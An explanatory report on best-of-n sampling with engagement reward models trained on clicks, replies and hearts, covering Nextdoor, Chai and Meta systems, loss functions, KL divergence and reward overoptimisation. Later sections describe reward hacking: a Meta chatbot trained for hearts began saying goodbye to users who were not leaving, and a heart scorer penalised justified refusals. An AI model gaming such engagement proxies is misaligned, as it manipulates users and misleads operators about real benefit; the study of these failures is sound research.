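# Best-of-n sampling against engagement reward models

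## What does it mean to pick the most engaging of several outputs?

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's output without changing the model. The model writes n responses to one request, often as few as four. A second model scores each response, and the system keeps only the one with the highest score.

The meaning of "best" depends on the score. In much of the research, it means quality as human judges see it. Social networks, chat apps and news feeds have also used scores that predict whether a user will click, reply or come back the next day. The system then shows the candidate that the scoring model rates as most engaging, which may not be the one people would find most engaging or benefit from most.

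The method works because a language model usually gives different answers when run repeatedly on the same request. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A request therefore determines a probability distribution over whole texts. A setting called temperature controls how much the texts vary. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so all n runs would produce the same text and there would be nothing to choose between. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common temperature range for generating candidates.

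### An example with four subject lines

In a hypothetical example, a resident writes on a neighbourhood website: "Hi neighbors, hope everyone is well. The water main on Alder Street burst this morning and the city says we won't have water until tonight." The site's operators want to email the post to people nearby. A language model, called the base model, writes four possible subject lines, and a scoring model predicts the share of recipients who would click on each.

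| Candidate subject line | Predicted click rate |
|---|---|
| Hi neighbors, hope everyone is well | 2.1% |
| Water main break on Alder Street | 3.4% |
| No water on Alder Street until tonight | 4.6% |
| You won't believe what happened on Alder Street | 3.9% |

The site sends "No water on Alder Street until tonight" to everyone on the list. A candidate picked at random would have had a predicted rate of 3.5% on average, so choosing among four raised the prediction by 1.1 percentage points. All four rates were predicted before anyone saw the email, so they don't show whether the choice raised actual clicks. The procedure also doesn't check whether a line is accurate or useful, so the site would have sent "You won't believe what happened" if the scoring model had predicted a 5% rate for it.

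The click in this example is an engagement signal: a logged user action that the operator takes as a sign of interest. Replies, emoji reactions and return visits are others. An engagement reward model is a model that developers train on such logs to score how likely a text is to draw the chosen action. (The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher number.)

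Two measures of success are common. Click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks divided by the number of times an item was shown or sent, so 46 clicks on 1,000 emails make a CTR of 4.6%. Retention is the share of users who are still active a set number of days after they first arrive. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes retention as the overall figure that companies often want to raise, and as expensive to measure. To measure a chatbot's thirty-day retention, an experimenter has to keep the same users on the same chatbot for thirty days.

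To find out whether selection changed either figure, operators run an A/B test, in which they assign users at random to two or more versions of a system and compare what the groups do. The website might send the selected line to half of its recipients and the first line the model wrote to the other half. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in clicks larger than chance would produce must come from the subject lines. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They typically gave each version 10% of the traffic and read the results after a week. Irvine and colleagues caution that tests run at different times are hard to compare, because the user base and the app both change from month to month. They therefore report only the difference from a control group that ran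 at the same time.

### Clicks in place of paid judges

Most reward models for language models have learned from people hired to judge answers. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. The annotators work from instructions. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to judge the factual accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness of answers from an OpenAI system that searched the web. They had the system quote its references so that annotators could check its claims.

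A person going through their inbox sees one subject line, with no alternative beside it and no instructions, and decides whether to click before reading the post behind it. The click is a measurable proxy for what the operator wants, which may be that people find the email useful. A reward model trained on clicks predicts what makes people click, so a subject line's accuracy affects its score only as far as it affects clicking.

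Behavioural data is attractive because it is cheap and plentiful. Lambert writes that getting the most out of human preference data can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons, while Irvine and colleagues had 50 million partial conversations from a chat app with millions of users, whose ordinary behaviour supplied the labels. Irvine and colleagues also argue that annotators find it hard to rank replies by how engaging they are. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023), from the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, makes the related argument that the human feedback behind general-purpose models mostly teaches them to follow instructions and carries little information about what the users of one particular site will click on.

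Behavioural data is noisy. Nie and colleagues used annotators' preferences as their main reward and user signals as a supplement. The user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, while the team could control the quality and make-up of the annotated set. Their annotators ranked replies by how engaging they found them, so a reward model can target engagement while learning from paid annotators' judgements. In this report, an engagement reward model is one whose labels come from what users did.

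### Three uses of the name "rejection sampling"

Papers on this subject often call best-of-n "rejection sampling", a name that covers three different procedures. Confusing them makes it hard to tell whether a company has changed its model or only filtered its output.

Rejection sampling comes from statistics, where it is a way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample from directly. It requires an easier density q and a constant M such that M·q(x) is at least as large as the target density p(x) everywhere. The procedure draws x from q and accepts it with probability p(x) / (M·q(x)). If it rejects x, it draws again. The accepted draws follow p exactly. Lambert traces the language-model use of the term to this procedure, with high-quality answers as the target distribution, the current model as the easier one, and the reward model as the filter. Best-of-n resembles the original only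 loosely, because it makes a fixed number of draws, compares them with one another, and always keeps one, even when all n are poor. The outputs it keeps are not guaranteed to follow a target distribution chosen in advance.

In work on live systems, "rejection sampling" usually means using best-of-n when serving users, as in the Alder Street example. This doesn't change the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nakano and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both use "rejection sampling" and "best-of-n" interchangeably.

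The name also refers to a way of building training data, and Lambert reserves it for that. Developers generate many answers to each prompt (10 to 30 or more in the successful cases he mentions), score them all, and then train the model to imitate the winners, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The rule for picking winners affects what the model learns. In Lambert's example, there are five prompts with four scored answers each. One rule takes the best answer to each prompt. Another takes the five highest-scoring answers overall, which in this case leaves out one prompt and includes two answers to another. The second rule favours prompts on which the model already scores well.

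Nie and colleagues used a variant at Meta. They kept the best of several replies to a prompt only if its score also cleared a fixed threshold, so prompts with only weak replies contributed nothing. Of the user-signal models they tried, they used two for this. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and the other whether the user would give a thumbs-up. This kind of selection affects users later, through the next version of the model.

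### Prompting, selecting and training

An operator can make a model's text more engaging by selecting among several outputs, changing the prompt or changing the weights. These three methods need different amounts of data, access and computing.

Changing the prompt has the fewest requirements. The operator rewrites the instructions, perhaps adding a few examples of successful subject lines, and can do this with any model that accepts text. It needs no training data, although someone still has to run an A/B test to learn whether the new prompt helped. Long prompts add some computation to every request. The main limit is that the prompt reflects its writer's beliefs about users, which may be wrong.

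Selection requires a record of users' behaviour, which in Nextdoor's case was about 50,000 training examples. It doesn't require access to the language model's weights, because a company can request several outputs from someone else's model through a paid API and score them with its own. It pays for the extra outputs and the scoring each time it serves a request. Irvine and colleagues note that doubling the number of candidates doubles the cost of generating the conversation, and they found that an artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by about 3%. The expense and delay matter more for a chat reply, which has one reader waiting for it, than for a subject line, which can go to hundreds of recipients. The site can generate and score candidate subject lines once and store the winner.

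Changing a model's weights requires access to them or a provider that offers fine-tuning. SFT needs a set of good examples to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs a reward model and many rounds in which the model writes text, the reward model scores it, and software updates the weights. Most of the expense comes before launch, and afterwards the model can write a single text per request. Meta used reinforcement learning for advertising copy. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the click-through rates of ads that differed only in their body text.

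Selection is also more limited than training in what it can produce, but easier to undo. A scorer can only choose from what the base model happens to write. If none of the four subject lines had mentioned that the water was off, scoring could not have added it, whereas training can make the model more likely to write such a line. An operator who regrets selection can switch off the scorer and immediately restore the old behaviour, while one who regrets training has to go back to the old weights.

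Some recent systems combine a trained generator with a selector. At the Chinese search company Baidu, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, trained a model to write a whole list of headlines for an item in one pass. They argue that separate calls would have cost too much and that independent draws tend to cluster around the same few phrasings. A second component then chose which headline each user saw. In an A/B test on a feed with about 100 million daily users, a generator with supervised fine-tuning alone lowered CTR by 1.5% relative to the original headlines. The same generator with a selector that learned from live clicks raised it by 1.37%, and the full system, with reinforcement learning and a more elaborate selector, raised it by 2.57%. Some of the improvement from adding the live-click selector may come from including the original headline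 among its options, as the paper describes it, which lets the system fall back on the original whenever the rewrites do worse.

### Where the method came from

Choosing among candidate replies by predicted engagement is older than today's chatbots. In 2017, Amazon's Alexa Prize, a contest for conversational programs, let owners of its Echo speakers talk to bots built by university teams. One finalist ran several small bots at once and used a ranker to pick which bot's reply to speak. Users had rated fewer than half of the conversations in the contest, so Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, tried training the ranker on conversation length, which was available for every transcript. With enough data, the length-trained ranker was better than the ratings-trained one at distinguishing replies that users had praised from randomly chosen ones.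 Advertising researchers did similar work. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) lists a series of studies, starting in 2019, that used online feedback to train models to write ad text.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes best-of-n with a language model and a reward model learned from human preferences, as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning that needs no further training of the summarizer. In the same month, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, built rankers at Microsoft from 133 million pairs of Reddit examples, using replies and upvotes as labels, and applied them to machine-written responses. They checked the rankings against crowd workers' choices but did not run the rankers on a live service.

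WebGPT made the technique better known at the end of 2021. Nakano and colleagues sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one their human-preference model ranked highest. With their largest model, people preferred the best of 64 to a single answer 68% of the time. In 2023, Chai in March and Nextdoor in December each reported placing an engagement reward model between a language model and its users, and measuring the users' behavior in live A/B tests.

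## How do clicks, replies and reactions become a score?

A log of user behaviour contains events, such as one person opening an emailed post at 8:14 or another sending a chatbot a second message, but no judgement of any text. To train an engagement reward model on the log, developers first have to choose which event counts as success and label each text accordingly.

Four teams have described these steps in detail: Zeng and colleagues at Nextdoor, Irvine and colleagues at Chai, and two groups at Meta. One Meta group wrote *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. The other, Han, Chen and colleagues, worked on the Meta AI chatbot and wrote *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Users of the chatbot can press on a reply to add a heart, called a love reaction.

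| System | What the label records | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Nextdoor email subject lines | Which of two lines for one post had the higher click rate | About 50,000 examples |
| Meta ad text | Which of two texts for one ad had the higher click rate | About 7 million pairs |
| Chai chatbot replies | Whether the user kept talking, didn't ask for a new reply, or gave a high rating | 50 million partial conversations |
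| Meta AI chatbot replies | Whether the user added a heart | 1 million examples |

### From log to label

Nextdoor had traditionally used the first few words of a post as the subject line. To collect labels, Zeng and colleagues had ChatGPT write a second subject line for each post, split users into two groups, and sent each group one of the lines. They divided the click rate of ChatGPT's line by that of the original. A ratio above 1.10 made ChatGPT's line the winner, and a ratio below 0.90 made the original the winner. They threw out posts with ratios in between and posts with fewer than 300 sends. ChatGPT's line won in 40% of the remaining examples. The team kept pairs with almost identical wording because users might have responded to a single emoji or a trailing "...".

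Pairing two subject lines from the same post cancels out the large differences in appeal between posts. A post about a fire will probably draw more clicks than one about a yard sale under almost any subject line.

Even after filtering, the labels still depend heavily on chance. A Nextdoor post went out in about 600 emails on average. Suppose half carried each line, and both lines had a true click rate of 4% (an illustrative figure). Each line would get 12 clicks on average, give or take about 3. In roughly three cases out of four, luck alone would put the ratio outside the 0.90 to 1.10 band, and one of two equally good lines would be labeled the winner.

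Meta's ad team used data from ads that had already run, so it didn't need new tests. Facebook let advertisers enter several versions of an ad's text, all written by people, and logged how each version performed. The team kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions (times shown). It then paired versions that differed only in their body text, with the same image, title and targeting, and labeled the one with the higher click rate as preferred. Advertisers usually care more about purchases than clicks, but purchases are so rare that the team found them too noisy to use.

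These pairs give a less controlled comparison than Nextdoor's. The tool that produced them also optimised delivery while the ads ran to find the version that worked best, so the two texts may have reached somewhat different people, even with the same targeting.

Chat logs rarely contain matched pairs, since a user normally sees one reply to each message. Irvine and colleagues instead labelled single replies, using three methods. Depending on the method, a reply counts as good if the user sends at least K more messages after it, doesn't press the button that regenerates it, or gives it enough stars out of four. Suppose the chatbot replies five times and the user leaves after the fifth reply. With K = 1, the first four replies are good and the last is bad. With K = 2, the fourth is also bad, because the user sent only one message after it. K = 2 worked best in Chai's live tests. The team also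 combined two of the labels, counting a reply as good only if the user continued the conversation and didn't regenerate the reply.

Han and colleagues first chose among hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down by checking how each reaction correlated with a user still being active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day rate of heart reactions went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. The analysis controlled for factors such as the number of first-day prompts, but people who enjoy chatbots may both react more and stay longer.

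The heart had the strongest association, but only about 0.1% of replies receive one, so a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right about 99.9% of the time. The team therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 100,000 replies had a heart, compared with about 1,000 in a random sample of that size. Each example contains up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply and the label.

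Adding enough hearts to raise their share from 0.1% to 10% inflates the model's predictions. It multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so a reply with a raw prediction of 10% has an actual chance of about 0.1%. This does no harm in best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the candidates, because the inflation raises every prediction without changing that order.

### Two ways to fit the score

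Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. The pointwise loss looks at one text at a time. Let s be 1 if the text succeeded and 0 if it didn't, and let p be the model's predicted probability of success. Then

loss = −[s · log p + (1 − s) · log(1 − p)]

Han and colleagues used binary cross-entropy as the loss for their heart model. If the model predicts a 0.8 probability of success, the loss is 0.22 when the text succeeded and 1.61 when it failed.

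The pairwise loss needs a winner and a loser that share a context. The model gives each text a score r, and a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry turns the two scores into a probability:

P(winner beats loser) = σ(r_winner − r_loser), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

Equal scores give the winner a probability of 0.5. If the winner leads by one point, its probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the loser leads by one point, the loss is 1.31. Adding the same amount to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so the model can lower its loss only by learning what separates the two texts, not by learning that the ad as a whole is popular.

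### Why Nextdoor and Meta's ad team reached different answers

Comparisons of pointwise and pairwise models by Nextdoor and Meta's ad team conflict less than they appear to, because the two teams meant different things by "pointwise". Nextdoor's best pointwise model picked the winning subject line in 66.85% of test pairs, and its best pairwise model did so in 64.98%. Meta's pointwise model was worse than its pairwise model at ordering similar texts, so the team used the pairwise one.

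Both of Nextdoor's models learned from head-to-head tests. The pointwise model took one subject line and output "yes" or "no" for whether it was excellent. In its training data, lines that had won their test were labeled "yes" and lines that had lost were labeled "no". The probability it gave to "yes" became the score. The pairwise model took both lines at once and output "a" or "b".

Meta's pointwise model had a harder task: predicting an ad's actual click rate from its text, with no second text for comparison. That rate also depends on the image, the audience and the industry, and the team expected real-estate ads to perform very differently from restaurant ads. A model trained on raw rates has to account for these differences, though they don't help it choose between two texts for the same ad. Nextdoor's labels had already removed such differences, since every post, popular or dull, supplied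 one winner and one loser.

The evidence therefore favours paired data more clearly than it favours either loss. An experiment by Han and colleagues, which used a public dataset of human preferences between answers, also supports this. They trained one model on full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and another on a single answer from each pair, marked 1 or 0, with the pointwise loss. The second model was only 3% less accurate, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. But its labels still came from comparisons with a rival answer, so the experiment is weaker evidence about hearts, which users give without seeing an alternative.

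Nextdoor's pairwise and pointwise models also performed similarly, with a gap of under two points. The pairwise model was ahead after one and two passes through the training data, and the pointwise model was ahead after three and four, so the gap is a weak reason to prefer either design. Convenience may matter more, since a pointwise model scores each candidate once, while Nextdoor's pairwise model needed a tournament of n − 1 comparisons to find the best of n.

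Papers use the terms "pointwise" and "pairwise" differently. Nie and colleagues call a model pointwise if it scores one reply at a time, even when it trains on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Meta's ad team uses "pairwise" for a model that is pointwise by this definition.

Declaring a winner also discards information. A line that won by 11% on 300 sends gets the same label as one that won by 80% on 3,000. A model can use the click counts and still control for the story's appeal. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), which compares ways of scoring news headlines, converts a score s into a predicted click rate of σ(α + β·s). Each headline test has its own α, set so that the predicted clicks add up to the clicks the test received. α accounts for whatever the headlines in a test have in common, and β, which is the same for all tests, measures how much the score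 adds.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Nextdoor's model was 66.85% accurate, only about eight points better than a rule that always kept the original line, which is a more suitable baseline than a coin toss. When the model chose ChatGPT's line, users had preferred that line 67% of the time, but the model identified only 37% of the cases in which ChatGPT's line had won. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that the original line won about 59% of the test pairs, which is how often the rule would have been right. Using a larger language model as the scorer didn't help.

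Meta's ad model reached about 57% accuracy on pairs it had not trained on, despite training on 7 million pairs. Chance differences in clicks probably explain part of this, because they can make the worse text in a pair look better. At 2,000 impressions and a click rate of 3%, close to what Meta saw in its later A/B test, a text gets about 60 clicks, give or take 8. Two equally good texts would differ by more than 10% in clicks over half the time. If chance reversed a fifth of the labels, a perfect scorer would have a measured accuracy of only 80%, and a scorer that picked the better text 62% of the time would have a measured accuracy of 57%.

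Nie and colleagues showed that noise of this kind can hide much of the gain from training. Three annotators judged each pair of chatbot replies. When the test used the verdict of one annotator, picked at random, training raised accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% at best. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. Those labels came from paid annotators, but noisy clicks should hide gains in the same way.

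Pair accuracy also depends on which pairs are tested. Nextdoor removed near-ties, which makes the task easier. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* computes pair accuracy on 2,892 of its 4,305 test experiments, the 67% that have a qualifying pair.

Han and colleagues report AUROC instead. Their heart model has an AUROC of 0.85, which means that 85% of the time it scores a randomly chosen reply with a heart higher than a randomly chosen reply without one. They tested it on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example. This figure can't be compared with Nextdoor's 66.85%, because the two replies in each AUROC pair usually come from different conversations. Best-of-n sampling has to rank several replies to the same message, which is harder.

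### Can a prompted model replace a trained scorer?

An operator wouldn't need the logs if a general-purpose language model could predict which text people will click on. Zeng and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-3.5 the post and both subject lines and asking which line was more engaging. It was right 42.5% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Always choosing ChatGPT's line would have scored about 41%, so the result is consistent with GPT-3.5 mostly favouring the ChatGPT lines.

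Later tests used headlines from the media site Upworthy, which randomly assigned visitors different headlines for the same story between 2013 and 2015. In *LOLA* (2024), GPT-4 picked the headline with the highest click rate in 37.85% of tests. Guessing would succeed roughly a quarter of the time, since the tests had 4.4 headlines on average. But no approach that relied on a language model alone matched live experiments.

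Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used the same archive to study a narrower topic, whether phrasing a headline as a question changes its click rate. They found 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Among real visitors, the question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the answers. Its predictions implied a drop of 0.045 points, which was in the right direction but only 39% as large as the real effect.

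Persson and colleagues then corrected the predictions by using human data to fit a second model that maps predicted click rates to real ones. A linear correction still gave too small an effect. Two more flexible methods gave drops of 0.079 and 0.072 points, which are statistically indistinguishable from the human result but only about two thirds of its size. The correction also needs the same kind of click records that prompting was supposed to make unnecessary. Finally, the test measures an average over hundreds of headlines, and a model can get that average right while still choosing badly in many individual cases.

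GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini are all well behind the best models of late 2026, so these figures may understate what prompting can now do. The figures don't show that a prompted model can replace a trained scorer, but its predictions may still be useful as a first guess. *LOLA* fine-tunes a language model to predict click rates, then starts a live experiment with each prediction treated as if it came from a certain number of extra impressions. Real clicks gradually outweigh the predictions as the experiment runs.

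### What the labels get wrong

Even a scorer that predicted its labels perfectly could choose poor replies, because the labels record what users did but not why. Nie and colleagues found four biases in the user signals from Meta's AI characters.

Users often give feedback later than the reply that earned it. Suppose a user asks for help planning a trip. The chatbot asks about the budget and, two turns later, produces a plan, which the user gives a thumbs up. The clarifying question made the plan possible but counts as a reply without a thumbs up, so a model trained on thumbs scores long answers higher than useful questions.

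Reactions also cluster at the end of conversations, where people say thank you and good night. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern in their training data, where a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart. A label based on hearts therefore favors warm goodbyes, while Chai's continuation label penalizes them because it marks the last K replies of every conversation as bad, even if the user left for a reason unrelated to the chat.

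A third bias comes from the different things people use a chatbot for. Suppose that half of all replies occur in romantic role-play, where 2% get a heart, and half in other chats, where 0.2% do. A model that scored each reply only by whether the chat was role-play would reach an AUROC of about 0.71. It would be useless for choosing among four replies to the same message, because all four belong to the same kind of chat. It could even make the choice worse if it favoured whichever reply sounded most like role-play.

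Earlier turns also distort the score. A user who enjoyed the first ten replies may give a heart to a mediocre eleventh. Nie and colleagues found that their models relied too heavily on signs of satisfaction earlier in the conversation and too little on the quality of the latest reply.

The score also depends on which users react. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed language models, with rates 10 to 30 times higher for some groups of prompts than for others. In its simulations, dissatisfied users respond up to ten times as often as satisfied ones. If 62.5% of answers satisfy their users, and dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to respond, only about 14% of the feedback will be positive.

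The direction of this bias depends on how users give feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that in two public collections of chatbot conversations, positive comments were rare and later turns often contained negative ones. Chai, by contrast, asks for a star rating on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings it receives are the maximum of four stars, so a four-star label does little to distinguish good replies from bad ones. Email clicks are less biased because Nextdoor knows how many people received each subject line and can count everyone who ignored it. With hearts, 99.9% of replies are labeled 0, including excellent replies to people who never use reactions.

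Han and colleagues found that their model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering the training data barely helped. The model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### Why a good forecast can fail as a target

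Despite these flaws, the heart model predicted user behaviour very well in one test. Han and colleagues took ten versions of the Meta AI chatbot that nobody had trained specifically to earn hearts, and had each answer the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared each version's average score from the heart model with the change in how often users gave it hearts in a past A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which still indicates a strong correlation.

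Averaging explains much of the gap between this figure and scorers' modest accuracy on single texts. An error on one reply matters little in an average over 10,000, as long as errors in opposite directions cancel out. The ten versions also differed for ordinary reasons. If one was generally warmer than another, it probably scored higher and earned more hearts, and the scorer's flaws affected both about equally.

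Scoring errors that average zero across all replies don't average zero among replies selected for high scores. Suppose each reply's score is the sum of its true appeal and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Among replies that score two points above average, the expected true appeal is only one point above average, and the other point is error. Picking the top scorer therefore favours replies that the reward model overrates. Training against the score can also make the language model produce such replies more often.

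A high score can be misleading at this stage if it no longer predicts the reaction, or if it still does but the reaction no longer indicates what it used to. The second problem occurred at Meta AI. When Han and colleagues trained the chatbot to score well, it received more hearts, but the most heavily trained version also began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

As a result, both Meta chatbot teams limited how they used these scores. Han and colleagues recommend using the heart score to block releases that would make users less happy, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety. They also warn that slow outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict from replies than hearts are. Nie and colleagues judged their user-signal models unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, so they used them only to help pick training examples.

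## How much does choosing the best of n change the output?

The effect of selection on the reward model's scores depends mostly on n. The effect on users also depends on how closely the scores track their behaviour and how much the candidates differ. The effect on scores is easier to calculate because some of the results don't depend on how good the reward model is.

### How often the winner outscores a single draw

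Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n texts from the base model. If the texts are independent and no two get the same score, the one it keeps outscores a new text from the same model with probability n/(n + 1). That is 67% for two candidates, 80% for four and 94% for 16. All n + 1 texts come from the same distribution, so each has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring highest, and the new text outscores the kept one only if it scores highest of all.

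Ties lower these figures. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1) when a tie counts as half a win. In its simplest example, a model writes one of two outputs, each half the time. Even with unlimited candidates, the winner ties with a fresh output half the time, so its win rate can't exceed 75%.

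A high win rate on the score is weak evidence that readers prefer the selected output. Random scores would also produce an 80% win rate with four candidates, and readers would notice no difference. With 64 candidates, the expected win rate on the score is 98.5%, but people preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to single answers only 68% of the time.

### How far the output moves from the base model

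Researchers usually measure the change with KL divergence. For each text, they divide the probability that best-of-n sampling produces it by the probability that the base model does, and take the natural logarithm of the ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the texts that best-of-n sampling produces. It is zero if selection changes nothing. A small value means that the system still behaves much like the base model, including in ways the reward model's score doesn't measure.

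For best-of-n, the calculation needs only each text's percentile u, the share of the base model's outputs that score lower. The winner's percentile is below u only if all n candidates' percentiles are, which happens with probability uⁿ. The derivative of this, n·uⁿ⁻¹, is the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a text at percentile u. With four candidates, selection makes the highest-scoring texts nearly four times as likely, halves the probability of a text at the median, and divides the probability of a text at the 25th percentile by 16. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, so the average logarithm of the factor is

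KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.19 for two candidates, 0.64 for four and 1.84 for 16.

The derivation of this formula treats percentiles as continuous, which assumes that the base model practically never writes the same text twice. This is close to true of long answers, because any particular 300-word text has a tiny probability. The formula appears in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and later studies reused it. For years, papers quoted it as the exact value despite this assumption.

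Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, and that the true value can be far lower when the same output is sampled more than once. In their example with two equally likely outputs, best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. With 16 candidates, the formula gives 1.84, but the true KL divergence is about 0.69, and it never exceeds log 2 for any n. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1.

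Short texts can easily break that condition. If a model writes one particular subject line 10% of the time, the product is 1.6 with four candidates. The correction favors best-of-n, because studies that used the formula overstated, if anything, how far selection moved the output for a given gain in reward.

### From a higher score to more engagement

A simple model links the score to what users do. Let S be a candidate's score and T its true engagement, such as the click rate it would get if the site sent it to everyone. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages among possible candidates for the same request. If S and T are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

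T = ρ·S + e

where e averages zero and is independent of S. Choosing the highest S raises S but leaves the average of e at zero. The expected true gain is therefore ρ times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

Accuracy on pairs gives an estimate of ρ. For two candidates drawn at random, the differences in score and in engagement are also jointly normal with correlation ρ. The scorer is right when the two differences have the same sign, which happens with probability

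accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Nextdoor's accuracy of 66.85% implies a ρ of about 0.50. The last column of the table uses that value.

| Candidates | Chance of outscoring a single draw | Upper bound on KL divergence | Expected gain in score (standard deviations) | Expected gain in engagement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.52 |
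| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1.18 |

The gain grows slowly with n. The expected maximum is at most √(2 log n), a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to bound what any selection rule can achieve. It takes about 31 candidates to double the gain from four, and about 600 to triple it.

The four Alder Street subject lines had an average predicted click rate of 3.5%, and the winner's was 4.6%. With a ρ of 0.50, if true rates vary as widely as predicted ones, the winner's expected true rate is about 4.05%, so roughly half of the predicted gain is real. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this overestimate with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

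### Why the Nextdoor estimate is probably too high

A ρ of 0.50 is a high estimate for Nextdoor because its test set excluded near-ties, which are the hardest pairs to order. If the team had removed the third of pairs with the smallest true differences, for example, an accuracy of 66.85% on the remaining pairs would imply a ρ of about 0.38. The gain from four candidates would then fall from 0.52 to 0.39 standard deviations.

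The two lines in each pair also came from different generators. Since the original line won about 59% of the time, a scorer could reach that accuracy just by recognising which line ChatGPT had written. When all the candidates come from ChatGPT, this clue disappears and the scorer has to find smaller differences among lines of the same style. Its accuracy on mixed pairs is a poor guide to how well it can do that.

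Label noise, by contrast, makes measured accuracy understate the scorer's ability. The 57% accuracy of Meta's ad scorer implies a ρ of about 0.22. If its true accuracy were 62% and noise had lowered the measured figure, ρ would be about 0.37, and the gain from four candidates would be 0.38 standard deviations instead of 0.22. For Nextdoor, the different generators are probably the biggest problem, because the clue they provide disappears when one model writes all the candidates.

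### When more candidates make the result worse

Experiments have found that extra candidates can hurt on average. This can't happen in the normal model, where a higher score always means higher expected engagement. The best-known experiment was run at OpenAI and reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so the team replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold scores of the selected answers.

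As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is overoptimisation: pushing a proxy so far that the thing it stands for gets worse. For best-of-n, the gold score's gain over the base model fitted the curve

R = d · (α − β·d), where d = √KL

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the benefit erodes. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The team chose this form using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it in a new test up to n = 60,000.

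Because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the gain declines slowly after its peak. If it peaked at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates, it would not disappear until 16, or about 24 million candidates. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

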